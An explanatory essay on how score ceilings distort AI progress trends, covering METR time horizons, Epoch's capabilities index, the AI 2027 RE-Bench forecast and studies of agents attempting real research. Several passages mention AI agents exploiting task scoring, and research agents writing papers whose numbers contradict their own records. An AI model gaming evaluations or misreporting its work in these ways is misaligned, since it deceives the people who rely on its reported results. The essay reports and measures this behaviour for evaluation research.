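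The results in finance and law are harder to explain away, because the filters affected neither domain. Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to score above zero in finance, and every model scored zero in law. Live Science quotes a much more favourable opinion from OpenAI's launch material, where Niko Grupen of the legal AI company Harvey compares Astra's approach to legal work to a discerning lawyer's. OpenAI chose which testers to quote, but both accounts could be true. Astra may handle many steps of a legal job well and still fail to finish the whole job, and models have up to eight hours for each GDPx task.

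## What does a score ceiling do to a trend line?

Benchmark scores cannot rise above the ceiling, so a plot of scores against time eventually flattens even if models keep improving at the same pace. The plot is steepest in the middle, where most tasks are just coming within reach. The test itself can therefore produce both an apparent surge in progress and a later stall. Researchers have tried to avoid this by putting many tests on one scale and by measuring the length of tasks models can complete instead of the share they solve. Both methods extend the trend line, but measurements of task length have also reached a ceiling.

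### Steady progress on a limited scale

The logistic model, a standard way to describe test scores, gives each AI system an ability and each test a difficulty on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose the best system's ability grows by one unit a year. The table shows its scores on three tests, each two units harder than the one before.

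| Year | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| 7 | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |

On the medium test, the yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks to 3, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. Someone who saw only this test would report a surge between years 3 and 5 and a stall after year 6. The surge would appear in years 1 to 3 on the easy test and in years 5 to 7 on the hard test.

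Random error makes the later progress even harder to see. On a test with 200 items, a rise from 50% to 73% is about 4.9 standard errors, while a rise from 95% to 98% is only about 1.7. The second rise would not be statistically significant, though it represents as much progress as the first.

### Can the curve be straightened?

If the logistic model is right, one can work back from a score to the ability behind it:

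ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score))

Converting scores to log-odds turns the S-shaped curve back into a straight line, but it also magnifies errors near the ceiling. The standard error of the resulting ability estimate is 1 / √(n × score × (1 − score)), where n is the number of items. With 200 items, that is 0.14 units at a score of 50% and 0.53 units at 98%. In the example, the error grows from less than two months of progress to more than six.

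Faulty items cause a different problem. If 5% of the items are impossible, scores can never exceed 95%, and the formula can never give an ability more than 2.9 units above the difficulty. On the medium test, an analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would calculate gains of 0.81, 0.62 and 0.38 units in the last three years, and would conclude that progress had slowed by half when it had not slowed.

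The best scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 can't show whether progress in mathematics sped up. They rose from 5% to 38% and then to 97.6%, in steps of 2.5 and 4.2 log-odds units, which look like a clear acceleration. But without the faulty problems in the old set, the first two scores could be as high as 8% and 62%, which would make the steps 2.9 and 3.2 units. The last score also has a standard error of about one unit, because only one of the 41 problems was left unsolved.

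### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single test covers only a few units of ability, but a chain of overlapping tests can cover many more. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which adds one term to the logistic model:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

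Each benchmark has its own slope, which is steep if its tasks are all about equally hard.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the old test and model B scores 88%, so B is two units ahead of A. On the new test, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, so C is two units ahead of B. C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many models with scores on several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

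The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method makes several assumptions:

- One number describes a model's ability. This works fairly well, since the predictions account for 81% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 40 results. But a single number misses specialised strengths and weaknesses such as Claudiness.
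- Scores can range from 0% to 100%. Faulty items and lucky guesses break this assumption, and the index inherits the resulting errors.
- A benchmark's total score is enough. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the underlying answers would be the same.
- The difficulty of new benchmarks can be estimated from low scores. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the hardest tests are too high, because almost all the data come from the flat bottom of the curve.

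The method makes no assumption about time, so if the results form a straight line, that isn't an artifact of the method. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On their scale, GPT-5 is 0.68 or 0.84 units ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Claude. The published index puts that gap at 20 points, so 0.55 units equals roughly 13 to 16 points. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports a similar current estimate from Epoch AI of 14 points a year since late 2024. The index has thus kept rising at about the same rate while many of its benchmarks have become saturated.

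### Has the index accelerated?

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95. This is just below the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. In simulations, the method usually detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend it only as a first warning.

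Two AI companies have since calculated their own versions of the index. According to the same Russian article, OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14. Anthropic's shows a much larger change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

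These results can all be true. A company that started behind can improve faster than the field as a whole, and public indexes don't include Anthropic's newest models because they are unreleased. The confidence interval may also be too narrow if METR chose October 2025 as the starting point after seeing the scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

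Combining benchmarks into an index only postpones the ceiling problem. If a new model scored 95% or more on every benchmark in the index, its position would depend on its few remaining failures, some of them caused by faulty items. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests on which the best models still get middling scores.

### Measuring task length instead

METR's time horizon uses the same logistic curve, but takes a task's difficulty from the time it takes a skilled person. The chance that a model completes a task is

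chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log task length)))

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's 50% horizon as 4 minutes. A horizon in minutes has a meaning outside the test, unlike an index value of 150, and it has no fixed maximum.

The human times are averages of successful attempts, with about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in these times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and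 the growth rate stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about METR's 2026 data, estimates the faster rate at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers already spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and can no longer increase that share so quickly.

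The steady rise of Epoch AI's index and the exponential growth of time horizons reflect much the same progress, measured in different units. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. At 0.55 units a year, horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months. Ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Calling progress "linear" or "exponential" means little unless the scale is specified.

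### A flat stretch in the scale

Equal steps in time horizon do not always represent equal steps in ability. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, reanalysing the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found the assumption roughly true overall, but tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

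This has the same effect as the steep middle of a percentage score. A model that can just manage 3-minute tasks is already close to managing 30-minute ones, so a modest improvement can make its horizon rise sharply. Systems from around GPT-4's time are the most affected. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's line may track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks the length of task that models can handle. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the line grows exponentially.

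### The ceiling on time horizons

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already describes this larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

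As a simplified example, suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and each of the 31 long tasks takes 12 hours.

| Model's true horizon | Chance of success on each task | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 15.5 |
| 24 hours | 67% | 20.7 |
| 48 hours | 80% | 24.8 |
| 96 hours | 89% | 27.6 |
| 192 hours | 94% | 29.2 |

Doubling a model's horizon from 12 to 24 hours adds about five passes, but doubling it from 96 to 192 hours adds fewer than two, which is about as much as chance alone would typically shift the result. A model that passed all 31 tasks could have a horizon of any length above a few days.

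METR runs each task six times, but six runs on each of 31 tasks provide much less information than 186 independent results would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be about 60%.

Near the ceiling, the treatment of a few doubtful runs can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model passes 26 of the 31 tasks but exploits the scoring on six of those passes. In the simplified example, its horizon is 62 hours if the evaluator counts the six as successes, 48 hours if it leaves them out, and 22 hours if it counts them as failures. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers check the ones it finds, but these checks don't settle how to count them.

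Faulty tasks have the opposite effect. If 3 of the 31 tasks were impossible, no model could pass more than 28, and the estimated horizon could never exceed 112 hours. Progress across a series of models could then appear to have levelled off while it was still fast.

### Exponential or S-curve?

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of 12 leading models. It accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They also considered an S-curve, but noted that its early part looks very similar to an exponential. They argued that nobody could predict when or whether growth would level off until it showed signs of doing so.

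Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagree. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). On their curve, growth in hours per year peaks at the inflection point, 6 June 2025. By their measure, mean squared error, the S-curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential (27 against 340).

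That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measure errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm. An error of 50% on a 2-hour horizon then counts 900 times as much as an error of 50% on a 4-minute one, so the result depends almost entirely on the newest few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues judged both curves on the data used to fit them. They acknowledge these limits and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, without offering a firm forecast of their own.

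The simple S-curve has since failed as a forecast. An S-curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the proposed inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the plateau could not be much above four and a half hours, but by May 2026 METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours. The curve also conflicts with the earlier data, because an S-curve's percentage growth rate can only fall, but horizons grew faster after 2024 than before.

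Ge and colleagues' main proposal, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it, each with its own S-curve. They place the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several S-curves can grow exponentially for a long time, slow as each part levels off, and then plateau. On this view, past growth looked exponential because new technologies arrived in time to replace exhausted ones. Whether that growth continues depends on the next breakthrough, which can't be predicted by fitting a curve to past horizons.

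### Why the old suite could not decide

Some algebra shows how long an S-curve can pass for an exponential. At any moment,

S-curve = exponential × (1 − horizon / plateau)

where the exponential is the one that the S-curve follows at the start. When the horizon is a tenth of its eventual plateau, the two curves differ by only 10%. In the simplified example with 31 tasks, passing 17 tasks instead of 16 changes the estimate by 14%, so a single task could hide the difference.

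At the inflection point, the S-curve is half as high as the exponential, and the doubling time is twice what it was at first. A change from four months to eight should be visible across several successive models. But the inflection comes at half the plateau, so if horizons were going to level off at 40 hours, it would come at 20 hours, where METR no longer trusts its measurements. The suite could therefore reliably detect a plateau only below about 32 hours.

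The data also ended too early to distinguish the two-part model from METR's exponential. The two give nearly the same forecast until early July 2026, and METR's chart on the old suite ended in May with Claude Mythos Preview.

A ceiling can also make growth look faster than it is. Time-horizon estimates become erratic near the ceiling, and a few lucky passes can make the trend look faster than exponential.

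### METR's longer tasks

Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. This is evidence against the plateau in Ge and colleagues' two-part model, but the update came only a few months after the date when the forecasts begin to differ.

Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but it is harder to establish how long they take humans. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so evaluators have to rely more on estimates. An error that affects only the long tasks would no longer cancel out of the growth rate. If the estimates for those tasks were twice the true times, the newest models would appear to have gained an extra doubling, or about four months of progress at the recent pace.

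The published trend could also understate the growth. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert and so make the long tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours. If difficulty flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in the models could extend horizons from days to weeks. A steep stretch would make steady improvement look like a plateau. They recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, so readers can see whether a bend in the trend comes from the models or from the scale.

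## What did forecasters infer from RE-Bench saturation?

Lifland and Jurkovic treated RE-Bench saturation as a milestone from which to estimate how much further AI had to go before it could replace programmers. In their "benchmarks and gaps" method, they predicted when the best AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, then added the time they expected AI to need to gain the skills that RE-Bench doesn't test. They developed the method with FutureSearch for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Their expected saturation date, 2026, still looks reasonable, but the forecast depends mostly on the added time, which is largely guesswork. Their December 2025 model no longer uses RE-Bench.

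### From a score of 1.5 to a superhuman coder

The forecast's endpoint is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 such agents. The agents must be able to write the code for experiments, but they don't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

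The method has four steps:

1. Estimate when an AI system will score 1.5 on RE-Bench without costing more than a person.
2. Estimate how many months each remaining gap would take to cross at 2024's rate of progress, and add them up.
3. Shorten the total, because better AI systems should speed up AI research.
4. Subtract a month or so, because companies have better models internally than they have released.

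For the first step, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve with a lower limit of 0 to the record best-of-k scores at 16 hours per task. They could not tell from the data where the curve would level off, so they assumed an upper limit of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reaches 1.5 in 2026, and changing the upper limit by 0.25 moves that date by around half a year.

An upper limit of 2.0 is generous, since the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks average only 1.67. The forecasters set the saturation mark at 1.5, below that average, to be sure that it was achievable. If the curve levelled off at 1.67 instead of 2.0 and had the same slope, getting from 0.6 to 1.5 would take about 40% longer. The forecasters also used only five of the seven tasks. If the two they left out had the most room for improvement, the average maximum for the other five would be about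 1.41, and the 1.5 mark would be too high to reach.

The simulation did not use the fitted date directly. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval (a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true date) from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. The medians were roughly the end of 2026 for Lifland and the start of 2026 for Jurkovic.

Jurkovic and Lifland both thought an AI system that scored 1.5 on RE-Bench would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it could sometimes work for hours with little help. Jurkovic expected algorithms to improve 5% to 60% faster with such a system than they did in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed.

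### The seven gaps

The original RE-Bench paper describes four ways its tasks differ from real AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialisation, cost and speed, and an allowance for anything they had missed. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so an AI system has to cross the gaps in order. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the AI system must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
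|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Complete projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
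| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The task-length estimate comes closest to a calculation. Lifland guessed that an AI system with a score of 1.5 would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, judged against the best human. METR had found that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes the time horizon about five times shorter. Lifland assumed a factor of 3.5 for going from 60% to 80%, which gives a horizon of roughly 2.5 hours. The median requirement was about 90 hours, just over five doublings away. At three months per doubling, reaching it would take about 15 months, close to the simulated medians of 18 and 16.

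The other estimates are based on less data. For complex codebases, Lifland treated a 25-fold increase in the amount of code as a fourfold increase in difficulty, or two doublings. Two doublings would take six months, but he halved this to three because nothing else about the tasks gets harder. FutureSearch's forecasters put the gap at 11 months, partly because suitable training data might be hard to generate.

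To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges with help from the model o3-mini and got 0.8 to 45 months. If each range is an independent 80% interval with a lognormal distribution, the result should be about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median near 4 instead of 6. Jurkovic's reasoning led to a gap of 6 to 12 months, but his median was 3. His one stated reason for going lower was that training on easily graded tasks might also improve performance on vaguer ones.

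Lifland later found a mistake in his estimate for cost and speed. He had considered how much cheaper and faster AI would become, when he should have considered speed and the number of copies. The corrected estimate would have been about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data used, instead of 6.9.

The forecasters disagree most about the skills that RE-Bench doesn't test. FutureSearch has the shortest estimate for task length and the longest for every other gap. Excluding task length, the median estimates sum to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch may have counted some of the same difficulty twice, because its reasons for the 14.7 months of "other gaps" largely repeat, word for word, its reasons for the feedback gap. The repetition could also be a copying error in the write-up.

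### Why the medians do not simply add up

The sum of the medians is not the median of the total, because each gap could take far longer than expected to cross but can't take less than zero months. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap extends 39 months above his median but only about 5 months below it.

If two gaps are independent and each is equally likely to last 1, 6 or 36 months, each has a median of 6 months, and the medians sum to 12. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, so the median total is 37. It is this high because a single 36-month gap makes the total at least 37 months, and five of the nine combinations include one.

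Correlation between the gaps reduces this effect. If both gaps were always short, medium or long together, the total would be 2, 12 or 72 months, and the median would be 12. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, because a development that makes one skill easier to achieve would probably help with the others. The median total should therefore be above the sums in the table, but by less than if the gaps were independent.

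### Faster research and an error in the code

These totals are months of progress at the 2024 rate, but the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development. Lifland estimated that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as without AI help, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. The simulation raised the speed gradually as the AI system crossed the gaps. It attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power.

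The resulting median dates for a superhuman coder were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Without a speed-up, Lifland's 42.5 months, counted from the end of 2026, would have ended in mid-2030, so the assumed speed-up brought his date forward by about a year and a half or more.

The code overestimated this effect. For example, if AI now makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the code put the halfway speed at 3.06, the geometric mean of the two. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5. That mean is 0.87, so the halfway speed should have been 1.87.

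*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters' December 2025 reply to the blogger titotal, reports that fixing the error moves the median about nine months later. That figure is for their simpler model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend without using RE-Bench. A note added to the original forecast gives the same figure in its account of benchmarks and gaps, but doesn't specify the model.

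Lifland had already changed other parts of the model in May 2025, which moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. In the largest change, which added eight months, he assumed that algorithmic progress gets harder as research accumulates. His new 80% interval ran from February 2026 to 2095.

### Was RE-Bench needed at all?

In a long critique of the timelines forecast, published on the Effective Altruism Forum and elsewhere in June 2025, titotal objected, among other things, that the RE-Bench step had no purpose. The time-horizon calculation needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a rate of research progress. METR had already measured the first two for current models, but the benchmarks-and-gaps method started at a future saturation date, so the forecasters had to guess what the values would be by then. In their *Response*, the forecasters "basically agree"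 and explain that the step was largely a result of time pressure.

This is a serious concession, though saturation could still have been a useful test of the forecast. If AI systems had still been far below 1.5 in 2028, for example, that would have been good evidence that the forecast was too fast. But a score of 1.5 in 2026 is weak evidence about whether the remaining gaps will take three years or six to close.

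titotal also objected to guessing the logistic curve's upper limit and then adjusting the fitted date by judgment. The forecasters defend both choices. They based the limit on METR's estimates of the maximum scores and on scores that people had already achieved, and they thought the fitted curve alone understated the uncertainty. They agreed that the write-up had not made the adjustment clear enough. Using judgment is reasonable when there are so few data points, but the forecast then shouldn't get much extra credibility from the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had the same curve, and the upper ends of their 80% intervals were still more than four years apart.

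Another objection concerned the doubling time of the time horizon. The forecasters lowered their median estimate from about 4.5 months in early 2025 to 3 months at saturation, partly because each doubling might be quicker than the last. But they used the lower figure even in simulations that assumed a constant doubling time. They accept that this was not ideal, but say it made little difference to the results. They also concede that Lifland's estimate for complex codebases may be inconsistent with the possibility that doublings keep getting faster, because he still assumed three months per doubling after several more doublings.

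The *Response* rejects most of titotal's other criticisms. Its general defence is that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI will arrive, and that judgment combined with a flawed model is better than judgment alone. This is a good argument for building a model and publishing its assumptions, but it gives less support to any particular date, because correcting the errors and weaknesses critics found moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029.

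### Could there be more gaps?

A list of gaps may also leave out skills that nobody has yet recognised as necessary. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but chess programs turned out to need very few of the abilities people use elsewhere. If crossing each gap reveals another, the sum of the listed gaps will always be too low.

Lifland has replied that earlier benchmarks were generally much further from the final goal, and that people knew this at the time. RE-Bench tasks are closer to the work a superhuman coder would do, which should leave less room for surprises. He still accepts the warning from cases like chess. The definition of a superhuman coder helps his argument because it excludes choosing research directions, one of the skills critics most often say AI lacks.

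Lifland's median for the "other gaps" row, which allows for surprises, is 5.5 months, only 13% of his total. That is less than his estimate for the cost and speed gap, which he miscalculated even though he had identified it. He made a separate allowance outside the model by setting his overall median for a superhuman coder at 2030, more than a year later than the model's December 2028, mostly because he expected the factors missing from the model to slow progress. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the forecasters' newer model, he writes that 2030 now looks closer to the truth.

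### How the saturation forecast has fared

The prediction of saturation in 2026 has held up better than much of the rest of the model. The record rose from about 0.6 in February 2025 to 1.27 a year later. At the same pace on a logistic curve, it would reach 1.5 around July 2026 if the curve's upper limit is 2.0, or around September if the limit is 1.67. These dates are rough because the two scores are not strictly comparable, and neither date shows that a model has reached 1.5.

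A forecast of slower progress has been less accurate. Lifland and Jurkovic mention a paper that predicted a score of 1 in 2027, which they thought was too conservative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04 in late 2025, though the same caveats about comparing scores apply.

In August 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a score of 1.5 would be reached was 31 March 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from 4 September 2026 to 22 October 2027, and forecasters gave less than a 1% chance of a date after 2029. Only 13 people had taken part. Their median was a few months later than Lifland's and more than a year later than Jurkovic's, even though the Metaculus question allows up to 32 hours per task, which should make the score easier to reach.

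Forecasters as a group were too optimistic about several other benchmarks in 2025. For instance, the blog Planned Obsolescence reported that its predictions had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. RE-Bench may have been an exception, or the comparison between its early and later scores may overstate the progress.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will match people at most work, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, this is a disagreement about the length of the gaps, which RE-Bench scores cannot resolve.

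### Why the newer model dropped RE-Bench

The December 2025 model has no RE-Bench step. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend, which AI Futures Project considers the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI. A forecaster can extend that trend to tasks that take months, whereas a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks doesn't directly show how an AI system would do on a longer project.

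The new model's median date for a superhuman coder is 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 for the two earlier models. Dropping RE-Bench did not cause the delay, since with median settings the date is about five years later than in the old time-horizon model, which didn't depend on a RE-Bench score either. About two of those years come from assuming a smaller speed-up from AI before it reaches the superhuman-coder level. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, counting the computing power needed for experiments adds one, and updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, add one.

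The newer model accounts for the gaps through the time horizon at which AI can take over a company's coding, which has to cover everything METR's tasks leave out. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, asks whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. In May 2025, Lifland had given more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps method because he thought it useful to estimate the gaps explicitly instead of raising the required horizon. The newer model is more detailed overall, but readers can no longer see how much of the forecast is due to gaps such as poor feedback or large codebases.

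METR's tests are also limited in how much ability they can measure. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that by 2027 METR would have practically stopped measuring time horizons, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to test on people. He would have preferred to extend a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers' work, but there were not enough good studies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters' expected dates have become slightly earlier and that they are somewhat more confident in them, thanks to better modelling and evidence.

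## What does AI do in real research once the test suites are full?

Forecasters had to guess how hard it would be for AI to go from a full score on RE-Bench to doing real projects, and studies of actual work now give some evidence. Agents handle most of the engineering in a research project, but they have so far failed to turn open research questions into papers that experts accept. Yet AI companies report that their models do a growing share of research, and METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. These findings can all be true, partly because making one step of research much faster speeds up the whole project far less.

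### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes hidden tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also has to approve it. To measure the difference between these two standards, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the 500 tasks. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

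Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, which narrowed the gap from 35 percentage points to 24, the models scored lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed.

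Some of the rejected fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others did not solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the code. These were small jobs, since the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so a model with a raw approval rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. The comparison also favours people, because they can usually revise their work after a review, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks better prompting and feedback could solve many of the problems. The result shows how far a test score can overstate the usefulness of unrevised code, but it doesn't set a limit on what the models can do.

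METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and approval rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it was indistinguishable from zero.

### Can agents answer an open research question?

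Fixing a known bug leaves an agent few decisions about what to work on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a task that leaves many more. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

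Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in to patch a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. The agents' success surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since 9 of 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

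The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do with their results. Their early hypotheses resembled the human authors' first ideas, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

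Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different scaffold, OpenAI's coding-agent tool Codex. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions. It also spent its whole model budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours of its allotted time left.

The evaluation covered only two research questions, a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team released the reviews and whatever logs they could so others can check their judgment. The original authors had far more time and computing power than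 the agents, but this probably explains little, because the agents running Opus 4.8 left much of their budget unused.

### A larger test on scientific papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and set the conditions for success in advance. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, one for each proposal. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match the code or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

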